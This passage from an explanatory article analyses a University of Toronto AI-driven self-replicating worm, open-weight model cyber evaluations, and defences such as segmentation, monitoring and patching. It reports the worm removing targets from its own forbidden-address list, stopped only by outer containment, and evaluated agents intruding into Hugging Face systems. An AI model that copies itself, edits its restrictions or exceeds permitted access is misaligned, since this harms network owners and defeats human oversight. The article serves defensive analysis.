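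That is correct for a worm already running on an open-weight model, but the controls still matter in other ways. They keep the strongest closed models out of such a worm. Someone building a worm might also want a commercial model's help writing the harness, which the company could refuse. Guan and colleagues say a future worm could use stolen accounts to reduce its need for local GPUs. A company could close those accounts, although the worm would then fall back on its local model.

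### Did earlier evaluations underrate small models?

If a small free model can drive a worm, earlier safety evaluations may have understated the risk. Guan and colleagues name four, published between 2024 and 2026, that found language models had not yet reached important thresholds for cyberattack capability. Two of these, by Wan and colleagues and by Rodriguez and colleagues, used simple harnesses and isolated exercises, in which a model has to break into a single deliberately weak system. A third, by Wallace and colleagues, assumed that an attacker would make an open-weight model dangerous mainly by training it further, but testing retrained models can miss what a better harness adds.

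Their results contradict the earlier ones less than this suggests. The fourth evaluation, by Xiaoyang Chen and colleagues, tested models against up-to-date defences, so its finding is compatible with a result from an undefended network. Researchers had also paid little attention to small models. Guan and colleagues say most evaluations covered closed commercial models and left the open-weight threat "largely unexamined". By their account, a lack of testing was at least as much of a problem as incorrect findings.

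In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models' ability to copy themselves, using a set of 86 tasks called RepliBench. They found that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of the component skills and were improving rapidly. A harness can turn such partial ability into a working system, as the Toronto team's installation programs did.

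It is harder to establish how much a harness adds. The 15 Toronto runs can't show this because they all used the same model and harness. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (Nordio and Lotto, 2026) compared a plain harness with a more elaborate one, using two much smaller models that need less than six gigabytes of memory. The better model solved 23% of a set of hacking exercises with the plain harness and 39% with the elaborate one. But when it had five attempts at each exercise with the plain harness, it solved 41%, using about 50% more computation than with the elaborate one. The weaker model went from 14% to 19% with the elaborate harness, and reached 20% with two attempts at each exercise with the plain one.

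An evaluator who gives a small model only one attempt will therefore underestimate what it can do even without a better harness. The Toronto worm had both a good harness and many retries. The results also count against the stronger claim that harness design is now the main limit, since the elaborate harness did little to help the weaker model.

Guan and colleagues want evaluators to test a model together with the harness an attacker would use. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton agrees in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), concluding that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". The firm sells cyber services and urges the US government to spend more on them, so it has an interest in the risk looking large. The principle is still sound, because attackers can choose their harness.

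### What evaluators have reported since June

Government evaluators have since published several tests of open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported on 8 July that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI tested the same model and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and concluded that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. AISI adds that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them.

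Later that month the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a starting point inside. Like FakeCorp, The Last Ones has no active defenders.

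Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete that attack in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An open-weight model did it about three months later, though far less reliably. On 1 December, AISI reported that two closed OpenAI models, tested with their cyber safeguards switched off, had solved a harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

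If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, some of them would reach that level by about the middle of 2027. The gap may change, however. AISI warned in July that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps. The research group Epoch AI has since found a slightly wider gap. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places the newer GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

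These findings only partly address the question the Toronto team raised, because the evaluators tested the leading open-weight models, which are much too large for a single GPU. A worm built around one of them would need hosts with several powerful GPUs working together, and it would find far fewer of those. The most direct evidence on models of the size the worm used still comes from the Toronto paper and the Palisade experiment, neither of which involved a defended network.

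### Two experts who take the threat seriously

Gary McGraw called the result "bigger than Mythos", referring to Claude Mythos, the model that had worried security teams most that spring. Mythos had shown how many unpatched flaws existed in company software, and Anthropic gave it only to companies responsible for critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. McGraw told Goldman that the Toronto result mattered more because it used a generic open-weight model that "just sort of grinds relentlessly, looking for bugs". In his view, AI has become so good at this work that even small models can now direct a worm, and he said such a worm can try any bug it can find on a target.

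His comparison holds for access, because nobody can control who uses a freely downloadable model, as Anthropic could with Mythos. But Mythos is far more skilled than the Toronto worm, which often failed to exploit even well-known weaknesses.

David Lie, a University of Toronto professor, told Scientific American that the work is a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures sooner. He sees the danger in the worm's flexibility, because it "can learn" while earlier worms could only follow their designer's instructions. Lie also described the technology as dual use, since AI that finds weaknesses for an attacker can also help a defender fix them.

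Lie is less independent than McGraw, since he works at the authors' university and commented on their manuscript before publication.

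## The case that real networks would stop it

Several specialists who commented on the worm in June doubted that it would get far outside a laboratory. They accepted the Toronto results from FakeCorp but did not expect the same in a working company.

Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that the worm was "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". He thought the paper showed that the approach was possible, but not that it would work reliably on a company network with even minimal defences. Jamieson O'Reilly of Dvuln had "no doubt" that AI-driven spread was a growing capability, but he told Goldman that companies' monitoring, login barriers and operational friction could change the outcome dramatically.

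Dan Lahav runs a security company that specialises in threats from AI. In the New York Times report reprinted by The Star, he said AI systems "tend to be unpredictable and clumsy" and can set off security defences by doing odd things. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University called the claim that the worm could target almost any device "technically correct and emotionally misleading", because malicious code has always been able to attack any connected device with vulnerable software.

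Papernot took the opposite view in the same New York Times report. "You have to have a perfectly secure system to defend against this," he said, adding that such a system is not currently feasible.

### Fewer weak machines

Every FakeCorp host had at least one planted weakness. In a real company, the worm would spend much of its time on machines it could not enter. On the FakeCorp network, it made about 64 attempts per run, and 32% of them produced a copy. If only one host in five were vulnerable and the worm chose its targets at random, about 13 of the 64 attempts would be on vulnerable hosts. By this rough calculation, the worm would make about four copies in a week instead of 20.

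The real figure could be lower, because fewer copies make fewer attempts. It could also be higher if the worm quickly recognised well-maintained machines and moved on, but FakeCorp had no such machines to test this on.

Guan and colleagues accept that they did not test whether the worm can find a few weak machines among many secure ones. They reply, citing Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, that outdated software and careless settings are still widespread in companies. That is a fair reason to expect some weak machines on most networks, but how well the worm would spread depends on how many there are.

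Larger models have broken into networks where nobody had planted a way in. When AISI tested OpenAI models on its harder network, Zero Energy, two succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. However, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching.

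Lahav's own company, Irregular, has tested one of these models on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Nobody can download these models, so the results are weak evidence about a model small enough to run on one GPU. They do show that a network without planted weaknesses is not necessarily safe from AI.

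### Would anyone notice?

FakeCorp had no endpoint detection and nobody watching for alerts. Agee pointed out that the worm scanned the network, tried repeatedly to break in and then tried to gain administrator rights. "Even a basic monitoring setup could flag some of that behavior," he said.

The worm made about 43 unsuccessful attempts per run, or six a day, and each would give defenders a chance to detect it. Suppose each failure had only a 5% chance of causing an alert that somebody acted on. The worm would then have about an 11% chance (0.95⁴³) of getting through the week without one. On average, the first such alert would come at the 20th failure. By then, at the average rate of the Toronto runs, the worm would have started about nine copies. The 5% is only an illustration, but even poor monitoring would probably catch a worm that fails this often, although not before it held several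 machines.

Guan and colleagues reply that their prototype was noisy because they chose not to hide it. They left its communications unencrypted, did not tell it to cover its tracks and gave it no tools for doing so, which produced regular patterns that monitoring software could look for. They stress that these patterns come from the prototype's limited scope and that a criminal could direct the same model to avoid detection. The prototype's visibility is therefore weak evidence of how visible a malicious version would be. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside assessment, similarly finds the tests "stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation".

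This reply addresses Agee's argument better than Lahav's. Stealth features would not fix faulty attack code, the most common cause of the worm's failures. A failed attack also leaves traces on a machine the worm does not control, so the worm cannot delete them.

Irregular's results suggest that evasion is improving more slowly than other attack skills. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate on evasion tasks rose from 51% to 52%, while the rate rose from 94% to 100% for simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting flaws.

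Endpoint detection also has a weakness, because it runs on the machine that the worm is trying to control. Guan and colleagues kept all their essential containment outside the virtual machines, reasoning that a worm with administrator rights can disable any protection inside them. The worm's code included a list of addresses it was forbidden to attack, and at various points the worm found the list and removed its next target from it. The outer containment still blocked the attacks. In a company, endpoint detection would need to stop the worm before it gained administrator rights, or at least send an alert to another machine first.

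### How much time defenders would have

The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half the network, or one new host every seven hours. A security team that discovered it after 24 hours would have three or four infected machines to clean. WannaCry, by contrast, replayed a ready-made attack and caused an international emergency on its first day.

Guan and colleagues agree that this slowness gives defenders more time to detect the worm and respond, but they expect that time to shrink as chips and models improve.

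Larger models already work much faster. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run through Zero Energy took less than six hours. The five days reflect a small model on limited hardware, so they aren't a general speed limit for AI attacks. But a worm without the tests' shared pool of GPUs would probably spread more slowly.

Extra time helps defenders only if someone uses it to respond. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated defence, explains that companies have automated the detection of suspicious activity and some scripted responses, but people still make the higher-level decisions. An alert on a Friday evening may wait until Monday, and at the rate seen in the Toronto study, the worm would infect about eight more hosts in those 60 hours.

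*BlueSTAR* also describes a breach of a real network. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that AI agents had carried out an entire intrusion into its production systems. The agents were models under evaluation, and they took thousands of actions at machine speed. The case counts against any general claim that a company's defences will stop an AI attacker, although these agents were not a worm.

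### Moving the model and finding a GPU

O'Reilly told Goldman that defenders have another advantage because a worm that uses local models has to move very large files around the network, which creates unusual traffic. He warned that this advantage will shrink as models get smaller.

The worm's two-tier design already reduces this traffic. Only GPU hosts need the model, so on FakeCorp the worm would have had to send it to at most five machines. A 40-gigabyte model, for example, would take five to six minutes to cross a one-gigabit-per-second office network. Such a transfer would look odd on most machines, but a machine with an 80-gigabyte GPU may well load AI models as part of its normal work. The 15 main runs did not test this, because the model stayed outside the test network.

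Requests to the model may be easier to notice than the file. An infected printer has to send hundreds of queries to a GPU host for each machine it attacks. A printer normally has no reason to do this, so security staff could set up an alert for it.

Suitable GPUs are also scarcer in most offices than on FakeCorp, where five of the 33 hosts (15%) counted as GPU machines. Guan and colleagues reply that Nvidia has shipped many millions of such chips and that cloud providers, research clusters and companies use them widely. But the worldwide total doesn't show how many a particular company has, and many offices may have none.

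The worm can still attack a network that has no GPU if its copies there can reach an infected GPU host elsewhere. Their queries to that host would have to cross the company's outer firewall, which could block them. Companies that do own GPU machines can also protect them more easily because they have only a few.

### How segmentation stops a spread

Papernot's remark about a perfectly secure system is close to the truth for a single machine, since one usable weakness may be enough for an attacker to take it over. But a network can stop an outbreak with much less than perfect security, because a worm dies out if each infected host infects fewer than one other on average.

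Segmentation, the division of a network into parts, lowers that average by limiting how many machines an infected host can reach. The upper limit is easy to calculate:

new infections per infected host ≤ hosts it can reach × share of them that are vulnerable

If a host can reach four others and a fifth of them are vulnerable, each infected host infects at most 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 others on average. The average will usually be lower, because some attacks fail and another copy may already have infected some of the hosts. At 0.8, ten infected hosts infect eight more, those eight infect about six, and the numbers continue to fall. An outbreak that starts with one host reaches an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 hosts, including the first.

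On a network like FakeCorp, each host can reach all 32 others. With a fifth of them vulnerable, the first infected host could infect about six, and the worm would keep spreading until few vulnerable hosts remained.

An adaptive worm can try any weakness it finds, so more hosts are vulnerable to it. If the vulnerable share rises from a fifth to two-fifths, the average number of new infections per infected machine in the segmented network rises to as much as 1.6, and the worm can spread. Defenders could bring that average back to 0.8 by halving the number of hosts each machine can reach, without knowing which weaknesses the worm was using.

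An average can be misleading when a few machines can reach far more hosts than the rest. Suppose 95 of 100 hosts can each reach two others, while five management servers can each reach 42. The average is still four, but a worm on one of those servers can infect about eight more hosts from it. Companies therefore need to protect such machines especially well.

Guan and colleagues themselves recommend segmentation and call their undivided network a worst case. They also recommend zero-trust designs, which make users and machines prove their identity for every request, even inside the network. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds two measures for known infections, isolating infected hosts and cancelling stolen passwords.

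### Tests against defended networks

Two months before the Toronto paper, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., April 2026) reported tests of an AI attacker on networks with AI defenders and on the same networks without them. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.6. The defenders used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller security model made by Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work.

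On two of the networks, the attacker had an hour to collect flags, which are pieces of data planted on the machines. The other two were more realistic exercises, in which the researchers counted the hosts the attacker fully controlled. The defenders in those exercises had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and its administrator passwords.

| Network | No defender | With AI defenders |
|---|---|---|
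| Small, 6 hosts | 6 of 6 flags | One host defended: 4 flags. All hosts defended: 0 |
| Larger, 30 hosts | 20 of 30 flags | One host defended: 18–21 flags. All hosts defended: 0 |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 hosts in about 4 hours | Claude defending: 6 hosts in about 12 hours. alias2-mini defending: 11 hosts in under 5 hours |
| Military exercise | Full control after about 48 hours | 0 of 15 hosts with either defender, in runs of about 5 and 7 hours |

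In their summary, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say the defender reduced attacker success to between 0% and 55%. That range leaves out the company exercise with alias2-mini, in which the attacker took as many hosts as it had with no defender. It also doesn't fit the tests in which the defender protected only one of 30 machines and made almost no difference.

On the 30-host network, the defenders got their perfect scores by stopping the attacker with firewalls that made every server unreachable. A company could not work for long that way.

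In the company exercise, the network had seven segments, but the attacker took over the undefended version without using any software flaws. It moved from one segment to the next with default or reused passwords and ordinary administration tools. When Claude defended the network, it changed the passwords for the company's user accounts but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and found the new passwords in the records. Segmentation therefore gives little protection if an attacker can log in to the machines that connect the segments.

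The same exercise shows that detection alone is not enough. alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Claude took about two hours. But alias2-mini took few useful steps afterwards and eventually locked itself out of its own machine.

The military exercise is the best evidence for the sceptics. Claude detected and fully contained the attacker within 48 minutes. alias2-mini put many of its protections in the wrong places, but the attacker still failed, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. But the defended runs were much shorter than the 48 hours the attacker had needed without opposition. It is fairer to compare them with the first undefended session, which lasted about four hours. The attacker took only three hosts in that session and none in the defended runs.

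*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in June, found the same split. In 20 experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 imitated five state-linked hacking groups, again against AI defenders with a half-hour head start. All ten attacks on a company network succeeded, taking two to 12 hosts each, while all ten on a military network failed or ended in stalemate. The result did not depend on which group the attacker imitated or which model defended. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the attacker took over the defenders' management software and used it to control other machines.

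Each of these runs lasted about six hours. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would have changed nothing, since the attackers on the military network had started repeating their searches. But many copies of a worm, retrying for a week, might find a way in.

Neither set of tests included a worm. The attacker used a much stronger model than Toronto's, so its failures on the military network are encouraging for defenders. But the attacker operated from one machine, and in the April tests Claude contained it by blocking that machine's address. A worm with 20 copies could still attack from other addresses.

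When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used a small model, alias2-mini, as the attacker, it captured none of 164 flags in eight undefended networks. It used a harness built for security testing but had only an hour on each network, while the Toronto worm had a week to retry. The difference in results may come from that extra time and from differences between the harnesses.

### An experiment that would settle the question

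Researchers could resolve most of the dispute by releasing the Toronto worm, with the same model and harness, on a sealed copy of a typical company network. The network would need many well-maintained hosts and only a few GPUs, and the worm would have to run its model on the GPUs it captured. Security staff would do their usual work without knowing when the attack would begin.

The researchers would add endpoint detection, segmentation and human monitoring, first separately and then together, and run each version several times. They would count how many other hosts each infected host spread the worm to before the defenders isolated it. If the average stayed below one, the worm would die out on that network, and the sceptics would be right about networks like it. If the average was above one, ordinary defences would have failed. Repeating the test with different shares of vulnerable hosts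 would show the share at which the average rises above one.

A test of the prototype would still favour the defenders, because the prototype does not try to hide. To build a version that does, researchers would have to add the capability that Papernot's team deliberately left out. They could instead approximate one by withholding a growing share of the alerts from the security staff and recording the share at which the worm starts to spread.

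## Whether patching can stop an adaptive worm

Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology, an outside commentator on the Toronto paper, told Live Science that "you can't patch your way out of it". The site used the quote in its headline without naming him, so readers could easily mistake it for the researchers' conclusion.

Guan and colleagues write that a patch for one flaw may close one route into a host but does not protect against the worm's other possible attacks. Papernot made the same point in the New York Times report reprinted by The Star, saying there was "no longer a single software fix" that protects devices from the worm. His remark in that report about needing a perfectly secure system is a much stronger claim.

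### Evidence from the test network

The Toronto results support the claim that no single fix is enough. FakeCorp's weaknesses differed from host to host, and the worm took over the host with the WannaCry flaw in eight of the 15 runs. Patching that host would have lowered the average number of controlled hosts from 23.1 to 22.6, assuming that nothing stored there helped the worm take over other hosts.

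Vazdar explained his broader claim to Live Science: "Patch one hole, and it finds another." That is plausible across a network, because the worm can move on to a different machine. On a single machine, it is true only if the machine has another hole. The team never patched a host and released the worm again to test whether it could find a second way in.

Papernot's claim about a perfectly secure system is true if the aim is to keep the worm off every machine. In the October AFP interview published by eNCA, he said that defenders "have to anticipate all the possible vulnerabilities the devices might present". But an owner who installs every update does not have to predict which flaw a worm will choose, because updates also fix flaws the owner has never heard of. Papernot also complained in the interview that people do not install available fixes, which implies that installing them would help.

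### A network with five weaknesses

To see how much patching could help, suppose that a network has five different weaknesses, each present on 10% of the hosts, and that they are independent, so having one doesn't change a host's chance of having another.

Suppose each of five weaknesses is present on 10% of hosts, independently of the others. A fixed worm that uses one weakness can enter 10% of the hosts. An adaptive worm that can use all five can enter any host with at least one, or about 41% of them (1 − 0.9⁵).

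| Repairs | Hosts open to the fixed worm | Hosts open to the adaptive worm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% |
| The fixed worm's weakness removed everywhere | 0% | 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% |
| All five weaknesses halved | 5% | 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% |
| All five weaknesses removed everywhere | 0% | 0% |

Installing one patch on every machine stops the fixed worm from spreading but barely slows the adaptive worm. Halving the number of machines with each of the five weaknesses protects almost half of the adaptive worm's targets, even though every weakness remains on some machines.

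The comparison makes the broad approach look slightly better than it is, because that approach takes more repairs. In a network of 100 hosts, removing one weakness everywhere takes ten repairs, while fixing half the instances of all five takes 25. Either way, each repair protects about 0.7 hosts from the adaptive worm. Which flaw the owners fix matters a great deal against a fixed worm, but the total number of repairs matters more against an adaptive one.

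Imperfect patching can even end an outbreak if segmentation also limits the worm's reach. If each infected host can reach only four others, it can infect at most 4 × 0.41 = 1.6 of them on average before any repairs. Removing one weakness lowers that limit to 1.4. Making all five weaknesses half as common instead lowers it to 0.9, which is low enough for the outbreak to die out even though 23% of hosts still have a way in.

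Real weaknesses are probably not independent, because an owner who neglects one update tends to neglect others. In the extreme case, the same ten hosts out of 100 have all five weaknesses, and the adaptive worm can enter only those ten, the same ten as the fixed worm. Removing one weakness everywhere would protect none of them from the adaptive worm, because each would still have four. Even 25 repairs scattered at random over the ten hosts would leave nearly all of them open, but the same 25 repairs would protect five hosts if owners used them to bring five machines fully up to date. On a network like this, owners should repair or replace whole machines instead of working through a list of flaws.

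All these percentages are upper limits on what a worm could infect, since many of its attacks would fail.

### The objection that owners could have closed every route

The prototype relied on published flaws and common mistakes. Guan and colleagues confirm that it exploited no zero-days, which are flaws with no public disclosure or fix. Installing every patch, correcting every setting and using strong, unique passwords at FakeCorp would have closed the routes the team had planned.

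Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University similarly told Live Science that organisations can still protect themselves with prompt patching, strong passwords and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity on top of a password. Dan Lahav, another of the sceptics, also told the New York Times that companies have to patch as many flaws as possible.

This objection defeats Vazdar's claim if "can't" means that patching and good settings could not work even in principle. But "known flaws" covers more than the flaws that a software maker has patched. Some FakeCorp hosts ran web applications with common kinds of programming error. If a company writes such an application itself, no outside supplier will patch it, and the company may not know that the error exists. Security staff know these kinds of error well, but someone still has to find each case.

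Multifactor authentication can stop a worm from logging in with a stolen password, but it does not help when a flaw lets an attacker skip the login.

The larger difficulty is that few organisations keep every machine patched and correctly set up. WannaCry could not adapt, and one patch could have stopped it, but it still spread about two months after Microsoft issued that patch. How much patching helps in practice therefore depends on how quickly and completely owners do it.

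### How long repairs take

Each year the telecoms company Verizon publishes a study of data breaches. Its 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). It found that exploiting software flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the study's 19 years.

Verizon also looked at how more than 13,000 organisations handled the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. They had fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, about six times the length of the Toronto worm's seven-day run.

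Verizon's explanation, quoted by CyberScoop, is that there are "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them". Data from the security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records, support this. Abbasi (2026) reports in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that organisations fixed more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year, but that the number of cases they faced, counting each affected machine separately, had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years.

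Abbasi gives a median repair time of nine days, while Verizon gives 43. The two figures probably measure different things. Abbasi's appears to be the time to close one case, while Verizon's is the time to patch a flaw fully, which would include the machines patched last. The longer figure matters more against a worm, because a worm can use any machine the owner has not patched yet.

The slowest repairs take much longer than either median. In 2025, 35% of cases were still open four weeks after CISA added the flaw to its catalogue, up from 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no near-term prospect of a fix. Qualys sells tools for automating this work, and Abbasi uses the figures to argue that companies need it automated, but the trend in the data does not depend on that argument.

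These figures can replace the invented repair rates in the five-weakness example. If each flaw starts on 10% of the hosts and 35% of cases are still open after four weeks, each flaw remains on 3.5% of the hosts. The adaptive worm can then enter 16% of the hosts, down from 41%. When only 9% of cases remain open, it can enter about 4%. Ordinary patching would therefore remove most of the worm's targets, even though it is slow, if no new flaws appeared.

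But new flaws appear constantly, and old ones remain on some hosts. If 58 old flaws each remained on 0.9% of hosts, an adaptive worm that could use all of them could again enter 41% of the network. The figure would be lower if many of the flaws were on the same neglected machines. A fixed worm would gain almost nothing, since any one flaw would let it into fewer than 1% of hosts.

Some machines never get a patch because manufacturers stop issuing updates for old products. FakeCorp included one such product, Windows Server 2008 R2, which Microsoft no longer supports. Papernot told AFP that many connected home devices have very poor security. A company that patches its servers but forgets its cameras still leaves a worm somewhere to operate from.

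Wrong settings take even longer to correct than software flaws. Help Net Security reports that half of the weak passwords and permission mistakes in Verizon's data took close to eight months to fix. The figure comes from a discussion of outside suppliers, so companies may fix their own systems faster or slower. Software makers can't send out a patch for a reused password, so someone has to notice it, change it and update every program that depends on it.

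### The first attack on Marimo

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw within hours of its disclosure. Marimo, the code-writing program on one of FakeCorp's hosts, had a flaw that let anyone who could reach it over the network run commands without logging in. Its developers published a warning on 8 April 2026 at 21:50 UTC. The first known attack came 9 hours and 41 minutes later, according to Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026).

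Within hours of the warning, Sysdig, a cloud-security company, saw the attack on decoy machines it had set up. Nobody had published attack code, so the attacker must have worked from the description of the flaw. In a later session of less than three minutes, the attacker copied a file of fake passwords and access keys that Sysdig had left as bait. Sysdig could see only its own decoys, so someone may have attacked another Marimo installation earlier.

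The attacker was probably a person. Sysdig describes someone who typed commands by hand, paused between sessions and came back an hour later. It also suggests, based on the attack's speed, that the attacker used AI, but its observations do not show this. The case shows that a warning can give an attacker enough information to exploit a flaw before any ready-made code exists. The Toronto worm attacked the same flaw some weeks later and succeeded in about half of its attempts.

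Official lists were too slow to help in this case. When Sysdig published its account on 9 April, the flaw did not yet have a number in the standard international catalogue, so security tools that search by number would have missed it. CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 23 April (GCVE, 2026). An organisation that waited for CISA would have started two weeks after the first attack. In the Qualys data, owners had patched only 12.1% of cases before CISA listed the flaw involved, down from 16.6% a year earlier.

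Verizon's median of 43 days is more than a hundred times as long as the gap before the Marimo attack, but this compares a typical defender with one of the fastest attackers. Sysdig saw 125 other internet addresses examine its decoys in the first 12 hours, and none of them used the flaw. Attackers also ignore most flaws. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which 1,363, or about 1.4%, were known to have been exploited, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

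Because attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, defenders can deal with the most dangerous ones first, as Bressers recommends. An adaptive worm would make this harder. Attackers presumably leave most flaws alone partly because writing an attack takes effort, which may not be worthwhile for an obscure program. A worm that writes its own attacks could try flaws that people had ignored. The Toronto tests offer only limited support for this worry, because the worm had access to published attack instructions for two of the three newest flaws and often failed on older ones.

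Defenders also tend to patch machines that face the internet before those inside the network, as The Hacker News advises in its report on the worm. This order is sensible for keeping intruders out, but a worm already inside can reach the machines that defenders left until last.

Patching also doesn't invalidate passwords and keys that an intruder has already stolen. If the Marimo machine had been real, updating it that afternoon would have closed the flaw but left the thief with working keys. Sysdig therefore advises owners of exposed machines to replace their passwords and keys as well as install the update. Replacing them matters more when a worm's copies share the passwords they find, because a password stolen from one machine can open another that is fully patched.

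### The cost of hurried patching

Patching faster has risks, though it is the obvious answer if attackers need hours to exploit a flaw and owners take weeks to fix it. Those risks drew attention in November 2026, after outages within a single week hit Microsoft's office software, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US air-traffic authority and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA).

The outage most clearly linked to patching was at the NSA. In October, a warning about serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, had led to urgent calls for updates. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), quotes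 his explanation. The NSA said only that the network went down during scheduled routine maintenance.

The other outages are weaker evidence. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had started installing in the summer, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. None said an urgent security patch was the cause. The government and the companies also said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by an attack. The Reuters headline that patches were "likely behind" the outages reflects the opinion of security experts and officials more than any finding about a particular company.

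Those experts do explain convincingly how hurried patches cause trouble. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches go into essential systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". The patches change components that many other programs depend on, so a mistake in one patch can stop all of those programs. The volume of patching is also growing. The Straits Times cites a Qualys count of more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft dealt with in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025.

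Delaying a patch for a week of testing is worthwhile if the expected harm from a faulty patch is greater than the expected harm from an attack during that week. For most flaws today, the chance of an attack is small. An adaptive worm would raise that chance for every published flaw it could use. Owners would then have reason to shorten their tests, even though the number of patches would make mistakes more likely.

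Owners can sometimes avoid the choice by closing off the weak part of a program while they test the patch. Sysdig recommended that Marimo users who couldn't update immediately restrict network access to the affected feature or switch it off. Guan and colleagues suggest removing software that a machine does not need, which leaves fewer programs to patch and fewer flaws for a worm to use.

Guan and colleagues also want faster ways to check that a patch works, and they urge owners to compare how long this takes with how fast a worm spreads. An owner might have time for a day of testing against the prototype, which took five days to reach half of FakeCorp, but even a day would be too long against a worm like WannaCry.

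### If models can find unknown flaws

Owners cannot close every route by patching if the worm has a zero-day, because no patch exists for that flaw. Suppose the network with five weaknesses also has an undisclosed flaw in a program on 30% of its hosts. The adaptive worm can then enter 59% of the hosts before any patching. If the owners fix all five known weaknesses everywhere, it can still enter 30%, about half as many. Without the undisclosed flaw, those fixes would have left it no hosts to enter.

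AI has already helped people find such flaws, including the PHP flaws behind October's warning. In November, the security start-up Calif said it had used AI to find a serious bug in Java, another widely used programming language. Both discoveries led to patches. Criminals can use the same methods. In May, Google reported what it believed to be the first zero-day exploit developed with AI assistance. According to The Hacker News, Google found it in a script belonging to a criminal group that planned to use it on a large scale.

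None of this shows that a worm could find zero-days while it spreads. The Toronto model often failed to exploit flaws that had been public for years, and finding an unknown flaw is usually harder. But the Toronto tests showed that the worm could use information about flaws that was not in its training data, so a zero-day found elsewhere could be a threat long before a small model could find one by itself.

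A zero-day also loses much of its value once defenders notice an attack that uses it. The software maker can then write a patch, which owners try to install before attackers reach their machines. On patched machines, an adaptive worm would lose one of its routes but keep the others, whereas a fixed worm that depended on the zero-day would have no way in.

Releasing a security patch can prompt attackers to exploit the flaw it fixes, because the patch may reveal the flaw even if the software maker publishes no detailed warning. In a November report described by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, Google said that attackers were using language models to study security patches, work out which flaws they fix and exploit those flaws.

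For the same reason, finding more flaws does not automatically make networks safer. Each discovery by a defender protects the owners who install the patch and exposes those who do not. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is "not quite as good" at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* likewise describes reports of flaws increasing while the capacity to repair them stagnates. Some programmes that accept these reports have already had to close because of the backlog. If discovery keeps getting faster and repair does not, an adaptive worm will have more published flaws to exploit, even if it never finds one itself.

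## How it differs from Morris II and other self-copying AI

Guan and colleagues describe their worm as "a fundamentally new class of threat". They claim to be the first to show one AI system that reasons out its own attacks, copies itself and keeps running on computers it has captured. Other researchers had already built AI systems that did some of these things. The best known is Morris II, which three Israeli researchers made public in March 2024.

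### A worm made of text

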